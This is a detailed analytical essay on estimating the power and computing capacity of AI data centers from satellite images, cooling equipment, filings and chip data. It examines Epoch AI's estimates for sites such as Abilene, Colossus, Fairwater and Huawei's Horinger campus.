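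For Omaha, Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power per building, but one building has 210.5 MW of cooling, which could support at least 175 MW even with a cooling overhead of 1.2. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference on the site's page. Google may have installed spare towers, or it may run its towers well below their nominal capacity. In either case, using the formula alone for this building would give more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

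Epoch AI describes the model's accuracy in several ways, and they are easy to confuse:

- In the two cases where it found the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right.
- In cases where it had some other figure to compare with, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.
- It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so one in five should be further off.
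- According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's actual capacity can be up to twice or as little as half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

The range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the largest error was originally higher, and that it then tuned the model using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new data. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide for a site that nobody has checked.

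Colossus 2 comes closer to a fair test. SpaceX's filing gives 210 MW for the site's first cluster, which has about 110,000 GB200 processors. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. The chiller estimate of 200 MW is 84 percent of that. Epoch AI was already covering the site in November 2025, before the filing, so the chiller estimate is probably independent of the filing, though Epoch AI may have revised the estimate since.

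Measuring the fans also adds error. At 50 cm resolution, an error of one pixel changes the measured diameter of an Omaha fan by 9 percent. If a tower's capacity grows with the area of its fans, the resulting error in power is about 19 percent. Missing three chillers in a row of 60 changes the total by only 5 percent.

All these figures are for companies with no particular reason to disguise their cooling. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect that a government could fairly easily hide the difference between an AI data center's cooling and that of an ordinary data center. A government could presumably also lead analysts to overestimate a data center's power by installing chillers it never intends to use.

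### Six estimates for Abilene

Analysts can reduce these errors by estimating the same quantity in several ways. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on total facility power, some of them direct reports and others based on its models of cooling equipment and chips. Images of the site show its chillers, as well as its substations and gas turbines, which also limit how much power it can use.

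The six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, which Epoch AI calls a relatively narrow range. Across eight buildings, however, the total ranges from 1,112 to 1,520 MW, and the 408 MW difference is about the IT power of four of the buildings.

Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, well below the range's midpoint of about 165 MW. The choice fits the more direct evidence. Crusoe, which developed the site, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which comes to 144 MW at the default peak PUE of 1.4. The chip count gives nearly the same result, since 50,000 B200 GPUs need about 104 MW of IT power.

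Epoch AI notes that the 618 MW Oracle later gave for six finished buildings also works out to exactly 103 MW each. This makes the IT figure hard to doubt, but it is weaker evidence for the 147 MW, because Oracle's statement doesn't include cooling, and Oracle and Crusoe may both have been quoting the same design document.

Epoch AI considers the number and type of chips, when known, a better basis for estimating power than the cooling equipment. The calculation reverses the earlier formula, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and then by 1.14. But companies seldom publish chip counts, so the cooling model is often the best method available.

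Backup generators are another useful check when a local government publishes the air permit, which lists the number of generators and the power each can produce. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, but Epoch AI warns that some install far fewer, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. Counting generators could therefore lead an analyst to underestimate how much power those sites use.

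### Fairwater: the wrong kind of fan

The model's worst known error was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that the condensers have 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across. They are slightly larger than the tower fans at Omaha, so they are big enough to be confused with tower fans.

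The type of cooling makes such a difference because evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, while warming a kilogram of air by 10 degrees Celsius absorbs only about 10,000. At Omaha, the nominal capacity of the towers is 15 MW per fan. Epoch AI now lists 369 MW of IT power for the Fairwater site, or about 2 MW for each of its 172 fans. The 2 MW figure is slightly too high because about a tenth of the servers use a different cooling system.

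The original figure was therefore about four times too high. If Epoch AI had treated 1.5 GW as IT power and assumed B200 GPUs, it would have estimated that one building held about 1.8 million H100e, compared with the current estimate of 446,000.

Other evidence provided a better figure. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that photographs of Fairwater suggest it is the 450 MW data center Microsoft was known to be building in Mount Pleasant. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's figure of 369 MW of IT power comes to 443 MW of total facility power, which is close to 450 MW.

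Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model as a source for its Wisconsin estimate, which uses images, company disclosures, filings and chip data. It still lists the model, along with drone images, for Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft's related site in Georgia, which it estimates at 636 MW. Drones can get close enough to show which kind of machine is under a fan, so they are a good way to avoid repeating the Wisconsin mistake.

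Forecasts for Fairwater have also been uncertain. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, but called this more speculative than its other estimates. The first building has less than half a gigawatt. It is too early to say how far off the projection was, because the later buildings could still be larger and Microsoft has since changed the design.

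### Amazon: no fans to count

The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard halls, which cool their computers directly with outside air and so have no chillers or towers to count. This is a serious gap because Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more IT power than any other in Epoch AI's database.

For that site, Epoch AI relies on images, regulatory filings, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and third-party reports. The images still show how many halls have roofs. If a filing gives the power for one hall and all the halls look the same, an analyst can multiply that figure by the number of halls. But this estimate depends on the filing. In a country that doesn't publish such documents, an image of an unfamiliar Amazon hall would give little idea of its power. Epoch AI does expect this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

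### Colossus: from a wide range to a firm figure

The first Colossus site in Memphis shows how uncertain an estimate from cooling equipment can be, and how much a few public statements can improve it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. It describes this as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW, but the range is so wide that 250 or 450 MW would also have fit.

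The timing of the image may have made matters worse. The Federation's image is from October 19, 2025, when the operator had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and was still building large cooling towers to replace them. By February 2026, it had disconnected or removed all the chillers, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who added the capacities of both systems in the October image would have counted some of the same heat twice.

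The substations provided a simpler check. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image that labeled one substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. A third substation, roughly the same size as the planned one, later appeared, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility announced the same figure in May 2025. The site also had gas turbines, so the grid connection alone does not show how much power the site could use.

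Epoch AI now estimates that Colossus has 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100e of computing capacity. The estimate comes mainly from public statements about the site's chips: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, citing more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, which agree well with the estimate. The B200s are only 13 percent of the chips but provide more than a quarter of the computing capacity, and satellite images could not have shown that they were there.

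SpaceX's filing described an expansion of Colossus 2 by at least 220,000 GB300 processors and over 400 MW, and Epoch AI used satellite images to judge whether it had been built. By June 2026, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power equipment about 900 MW. Epoch AI concluded that the expansion was complete and listed the 946 MW that the filing implied. The cooling estimate is 10 percent lower, well within the model's usual error, but the gap could also mean that the last part of the expansion was not yet built.

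In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which made it the largest known AI data center by power. Epoch AI now lists it at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, which puts it second, behind New Carlisle. The earlier power estimate was 32 percent above the current one. That error is within the factor of 1.4, but it was enough to change which company appeared to have the most powerful site in the world.

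### Heim and Pilz's objection

The results from Abilene and Colossus 2 mostly answer Heim and Pilz's 2024 objection that images reveal little about a site's power. Their objection still holds for the number and type of chips when images are used alone, but other records can fill part of the gap.

The most important of these records are Epoch AI's estimates of which companies own which chips. When Epoch AI doesn't know what is inside a data center, it looks at which chips the owner was acquiring at the time and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of Google's TPU v6e and TPU v7 chips. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia B200s.

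This is reasonable for a company that buys one main type of chip at a time. It is less reliable for a single building, because a company can put its newest chips in one building and older ones in another. An operator can also replace old chips with new ones of the same total power without changing anything outside the building.

The table shows how much depends on this assumption. It lists the calculated computing capacity per 100 MW of IT power for sites in Epoch AI's database.

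| Chips | Site | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Google chips in a building that opened in April 2024 | Omaha, Building 1 | 51,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus, September 2024 | 72,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | New Carlisle | 79,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | Abilene, Building 1 | 123,000 |
| Google chips in a building that opened around June 2026 | Omaha, Building 3 | 141,000 |
| Google chips in a building expected in July 2028 | Omaha, Building 5 | 508,000 |

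Epoch AI assumes that every building at Omaha has 79 MW of IT power, but it estimates the computing capacity of the first at 40,000 H100e and the fifth at 401,000. This tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about chips, and it is much larger than any plausible error in the cooling model.

The reasoning could also be circular, because some of the ownership estimates are themselves based on data centers. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips are based on its analysis of xAI's sites, and its figures for Amazon's chips are partly based on its analysis of Amazon's sites. Epoch AI says it avoids this problem by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. For xAI, that probably leaves very little, so the estimates for both Colossus sites depend heavily on what Musk and his companies have disclosed.

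Ownership data also cannot help with chips that have no known owner, which made up about 22 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used. An analyst who found an unfamiliar site with such chips would have to guess their type from the building's age, the country and the amount of cooling.

### What comes from the image

Most of the numbers in the calculation come from somewhere other than the image:

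| Input | Can an image show it? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Type of cooling | Usually, if the image is sharp | Drone images, permits |
| Number of units, number and size of fans | Yes, unless the equipment is indoors | Permits |
| Heat removed by each unit | No | Manufacturers' specifications |
| Spare units and operating temperatures | No | Engineering documents |
| Cooling overhead and peak PUE | No | Industry averages, company reports |
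| Type of chip | No | Company statements, ownership data |
| Power and speed of each chip | No | Data sheets |
| Owner of the chips | Sometimes suggested by the building's design | Filings, company statements |
| User of the chips | No | Announcements, news reports |

A data center's user is often the hardest detail to find out. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given data center is often secret. It lists OpenAI as only a "likely" user of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, and marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha data center as speculative, even though Google owns both DeepMind and the data center.

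Epoch AI saw no major changes at the first Colossus site between February and June 2026. The cooling towers were the same, and the only addition it mentions is some solar panels. During that time, however, Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, gained the right to use all 276,000 H100e at the site. Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and an outsider cannot work out each company's share by counting cooling fans.

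## Judging whether a site is running: Huawei's Horinger campus

Installed cooling equipment can be idle, as the cold rooftop units at Vineland, New Jersey, showed, so analysts look for signs that it is in use. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses several such signs to conclude that three buildings at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, were running.

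### Colored traces on fans

A turning fan can leave smears of color in a satellite image. Many satellites record red, green and blue at slightly different moments, so a moving object appears in a different place in each color. Upstream Tech's *Strange sightings in satellite imagery* shows a plane that looks like several overlapping planes in different colors. Brockmann Consult, a company that works with satellite data, says a jet can move several tens of meters between colors. At 250 meters per second, a jet takes a fifth of a second to cover 50 meters, so the delay is probably about that long.

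The delay varies between satellites, but even a much shorter one is enough to reveal a spinning fan. Suppose a fan 5.5 m across, like those at Google's Omaha data center, turns twice a second. In 0.02 seconds, its blades turn about 14 degrees and their tips move 70 cm, or more than two pixels at 30 cm resolution. If the fan is still, the blades appear in the same place in every color, so they produce no color fringes.

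Small fans are harder to judge. The sharpest satellites usually record brightness in 30 cm pixels but color in pixels about four times as wide, and software combines the two. A 5.5 m tower fan is between four and five color pixels wide, while a 95 cm chiller fan is narrower than one.

Poorly aligned color layers can also produce colored fringes. Those would also appear on roof edges and parked cars, so an analyst can test for misalignment by checking something stationary nearby. A spinning fan can also look still. If it has eight identical blades and turns exactly 45 degrees between color captures, each blade lands where its neighbor was. This is unlikely to happen to a whole row of fans in several images.

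Colored traces are good evidence that a fan was turning when the satellite passed, but they don't show how much heat the fan was removing. Technicians may have been testing it before any servers arrived, or the wind may have been turning it. A motionless fan is weak evidence that a building is off, because operators install spare units and need fewer fans in cold weather.

### Vapor, cars and cranes

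In cold or humid air, some of the water vapor from a cooling tower condenses into a white plume. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, proposed looking for these plumes to monitor nuclear facilities. They used declassified photographs from Corona, an early American spy satellite program, to show that 1 m images could reveal plumes inside and downwind of large natural-draft cooling towers. These are the tall, wide chimneys familiar from power stations. A data center's towers are far smaller, so their plumes are presumably harder to see.

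A plume is better evidence than a turning fan because it shows that the tower is getting rid of heat. But that heat may come from electric heaters, which engineers often use in place of servers to test the cooling before a data center opens. A missing plume means little on a warm, dry day, when the vapor mixes into the air without condensing. It means more if a neighboring tower has a plume in the same image, since both towers had much the same weather.

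Parked cars show that people are working at a building, but those people may be electricians or technicians installing servers. A crane over a roof usually means that builders still have something heavy to lift, which is a good reason to doubt that the building is in full use. When the crane leaves, the outside work is probably nearly over, but the servers may still be months away. Cars and cranes are therefore most useful in combination with other signs.

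### What thermal images add

Thermal images record heat more directly and can be taken at night. The free ones come from Landsat, whose thermal cameras have pixels about 100 m wide, so a hall of 100,000 square meters covers only ten pixels. If a bank of chillers fills a tenth of a pixel and is 10 degrees Celsius warmer than its surroundings, the whole pixel appears about 1 degree warmer. A sunlit dark roof nearby could easily have the same effect.

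Coarse thermal images can still detect heat from a huge building if it is warm all over. Zhang and von Hippel showed that Landsat-5 could detect the warm roofs of large gaseous-diffusion uranium-enrichment plants, which use enormous amounts of electricity. A data center is harder to detect because its cooling system moves heat from the hall to machines that cover a much smaller area.

The British company SatVu advertises thermal images with 3.5 m pixels, so about 8,200 pixels would cover the same hall. A 5.5 m tower fan would be less than two pixels across. These images could plausibly show which rows of equipment are warm, but they couldn't reliably show which fans are. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for most campuses.

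SatVu says its images can reveal which substation units are under load and whether an operator's claimed capacity matches the heat they show. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, but it doesn't compare the images with the mine's measured power. It also promises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather", which cannot be right, because clouds block thermal infrared and a satellite can image a site only when it passes over.

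SatVu published these claims in January 2026, more than two months before it launched HotSat-2 on March 30, so they are the seller's predictions of what the satellite would do. The company's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed about six months after its 2023 launch, so a successful launch doesn't guarantee lasting service. Before subscribing, an investor should ask for a recent HotSat-2 image of a data center whose power use is already known.

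Even a perfect thermal image would not directly measure a site's power use. For the same amount of heat, doubling the airflow through a chiller halves the rise in air temperature, so a cooler chiller may be removing as much heat as a warmer one. Evaporative towers are especially difficult to assess because much of their heat leaves as water vapor.

Thermal drones like the one at Vineland can work on cloudy days, because they fly below the clouds.

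### Which buildings at Horinger to count

Horinger is about 400 kilometers from Beijing, in an area where the Chinese government encourages companies to build data centers because land and energy are plentiful. Local authorities count 62 data center projects there at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). China Mobile and several banks also have sites in the area, so an analyst first has to identify which buildings belong to Huawei.

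Huawei's campus has three zones, called West, South and North. Their three-story buildings are nearly identical, but the cooling equipment is very different. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another has no visible cooling equipment. The South zone's buildings have many more cooling towers and chillers.

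Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The cooling equipment there had not changed for at least six months, so it was less likely that builders were still installing it. This left four apparently complete buildings, 1 and 2 in the West zone and 4 and 5 in the South. An analyst measuring only floor area would have counted the North zone as well.

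### From cleared land to three running buildings

Epoch AI's log for this site, *Huawei Horinger*, lists seven sharp images. The table shows its main entries, with the IT power Epoch AI counts as running on each date.

| Date | What the log records | Running IT power |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones | 0 MW |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete; Building 4 still lacks several cooling towers; Buildings 2 and 5 are shells | 0 MW |
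| June 8, 2025 | Paving around Building 4 is mostly complete; Building 5 has yet to get its cooling and generators | 0 MW |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 has colored traces on some tower fans | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Building 1 has vapor over some towers; Building 4 has new towers, but also a crane and no visible vapor | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 has colored traces on some fans and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
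| June 7, 2026 | Building 2 is structurally complete, with some construction equipment still around it | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 has colored traces on some fans | 170 MW |

The evidence of operation is strongest for Building 1. Its fans were turning in June 2025 and vapor was rising from its towers almost nine months later, in March 2026. If the building was only being tested, the test was very long. The March image shows no plumes from Building 4's new towers. They probably would have had plumes if they had been removing much heat, since Building 1's towers did in the same weather.

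The evidence that Building 5 was running is the weakest, although the building accounts for 83 of the 170 MW. The evidence in the log is a finished exterior and colored traces in one image. If technicians were only testing the fans that day, the campus had 87 MW running, about half the published figure.

For Building 2, Epoch AI allows three months after structural completion for installing the servers. Building 5 still needed some outside work on May 12, so the same rule would put its opening no earlier than August 12, six days before the image that shows its fans turning. The building may well have been running by then, but it is less clear that it was running at its full 83 MW.

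### How precise the dates are

For each building, the log records the date of the first image in which it looked operational. Building 4 was not in full operation on March 5, 2026, but appeared to be by May 12, so the change happened within a 68-day window whose midpoint is April 8. Part of the building may have been running before March 5, because Epoch AI ruled out only full operation.

For Building 5, the window is 98 days, from May 12 to August 18. The midpoint is June 30, but that date would leave little time to finish the building and install its servers, so the date of the later image is probably the better estimate.

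Building 1 most likely opened in the 107 days between the satellite images of February 24 and June 11, 2025. It could have opened earlier, because it was already structurally complete in the February image and the log has no entry on whether its fans were running that day.

The buildings' appearance would have been a poor guide to these dates. In February 2025, Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers, but it took almost 15 more months to reach full operation. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a building opens five months after its roof is finished would have given a date of July 2025 at the latest, ten months too early.

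The newest image, from August 20, 2026, was 78 days old when Epoch AI updated the page on November 6. By then, the best evidence about Building 2 was a local government announcement that the building had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was complete and added three months for the servers to estimate an opening date of December 22. Describing the campus in November as having three running buildings therefore partly meant assuming that nothing had changed since August.

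### What the 286 MW refers to

Press coverage of Horinger often gives its capacity as 286 MW. Cottier and Bye estimated this figure from the cooling equipment, and they state that it is IT power, not total facility power. It covers what all four buildings could support, including Building 2, which was not yet running.

The site log lists 216 MW for the same four buildings, apparently because Epoch AI adjusts for empty racks. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, which reduces 286 MW to 217 MW. Without that adjustment, the three running buildings would have about 224 MW instead of 170 MW.

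This makes the adjustment as important as many of the measurements from the images. It is also an average for an area that includes other companies' data centers. Huawei's newest AI buildings could be fuller than average because demand for the chips is high, or emptier because they have just opened.

Epoch AI says total facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. At that ratio, the four buildings would need about 372 MW in total with every rack full, or 281 MW with 76 percent of the racks full. The three running buildings would need about 221 MW.

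Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports that Epoch AI checked its estimate of 286 MW against figures for the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Xataka doesn't specify whether these figures are for total power or IT power. If they are for IT power, the substation figure is 6 percent above the estimate and the generator figure is 20 percent below it, which is reasonable agreement for this kind of work.

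If they are total power, the checks support the 216 MW in the log better than the 286 MW in the headlines. A 304 MW substation could not supply the 372 MW that four full buildings need, unless the campus had another source of electricity or lost very little to cooling. It could supply them at 76 percent occupancy. The generators could cover the three running buildings but not all four.

### From power to Huawei's chips

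Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older Ascend 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The images provided the number and size of the cooling units and most of the opening dates. The chip types came from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, on the assumption that chips go into service four months after sale. Building 1, which opened first, was estimated to have a mix of the two chips, and the others only the 910C. The speed of the 910C, about 0.76 H100e, came from Huawei's disclosures.

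The sales data also provide a rough check on the total. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken a little over a tenth of them. That share is plausible for one of the company's main AI sites, but it doesn't confirm the total, because half or twice as many chips would also have been possible.

The chip type is less uncertain here than at other Chinese sites because Huawei makes its own chips. Elsewhere in China, a building could hold smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into the country through 2025. If the 170 MW at Horinger powered Nvidia B200s instead, the formula from the previous section would give about 206,000 H100e, two and a half times the estimate for Huawei chips.

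According to official documents cited by ABC Color, the Horinger New Area has 146,000 petaflops of computing capacity used mainly for AI (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone is equivalent to about 160,000 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, more than the official total for the whole area.

The two figures may still be compatible, because ABC Color doesn't specify whether the official total is for 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. These chips do 16-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of 8-bit, so if the total is for 16-bit, Huawei's share would be 80,000 of the 146,000 petaflops. If it is for 8-bit, either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or the official total is incomplete.

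### Comparison with Colossus 2

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Cottier and Bye rank as the largest AI data center in the world. Across the 90 percent interval for Horinger, that share ranges from about 3 to 13 percent, so the campus is much smaller than Colossus 2 even at the top of the interval.

The gap is much smaller in IT power, where Horinger's 170 MW is 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946 MW. Most of the remaining difference comes from the chips. Horinger has about 48,000 H100e per 100 MW, compared with about 118,000 at Colossus 2.

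Horinger is also not China's largest known site. Cottier and Bye say two others are likely to match or slightly exceed it. For one of them, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100e, about 50 percent more than Horinger, so "slightly" seems to understate the difference.

Assessing the next building, Building 6, will depend even more on announcements. It was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Its projected power of 135 MW is based on a report that the building can hold 100,000 AI chips. Another report mentions an unconfirmed second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings. Images can show whether work on the additional buildings starts, but so far the log records no work even on Building 3.

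### Running and busy

A running data center may use much less power than its equipment allows. The study that checked American data center addresses against Esri's aerial images had to assume how much of their capacity its 403 sites were using. Brownstein reports in *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* that the sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, depending on that assumption.

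In China, the gap between installed and useful capacity may be larger. Tencent has estimated that GPUs in Chinese computing centers are in use less than 30 percent of the time on average, according to press reports cited by ABC Color. Idle chips still draw some electricity and need cooling, so this does not mean that the centers use only 30 percent of their power. In a satellite image, a few turning fans would look much the same whether the chips were busy or idle.

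Tencent's figure is an average for the country and may not apply to Huawei. Another company at Horinger, Xuanwu Zhisuan, told the news agency EFE that it installs only enough computing capacity for its contracted orders, plus 10 percent for peaks in demand. If so, its chips are probably busier than most, though an analyst would learn this from the company's contracts rather than from images of its cooling towers.
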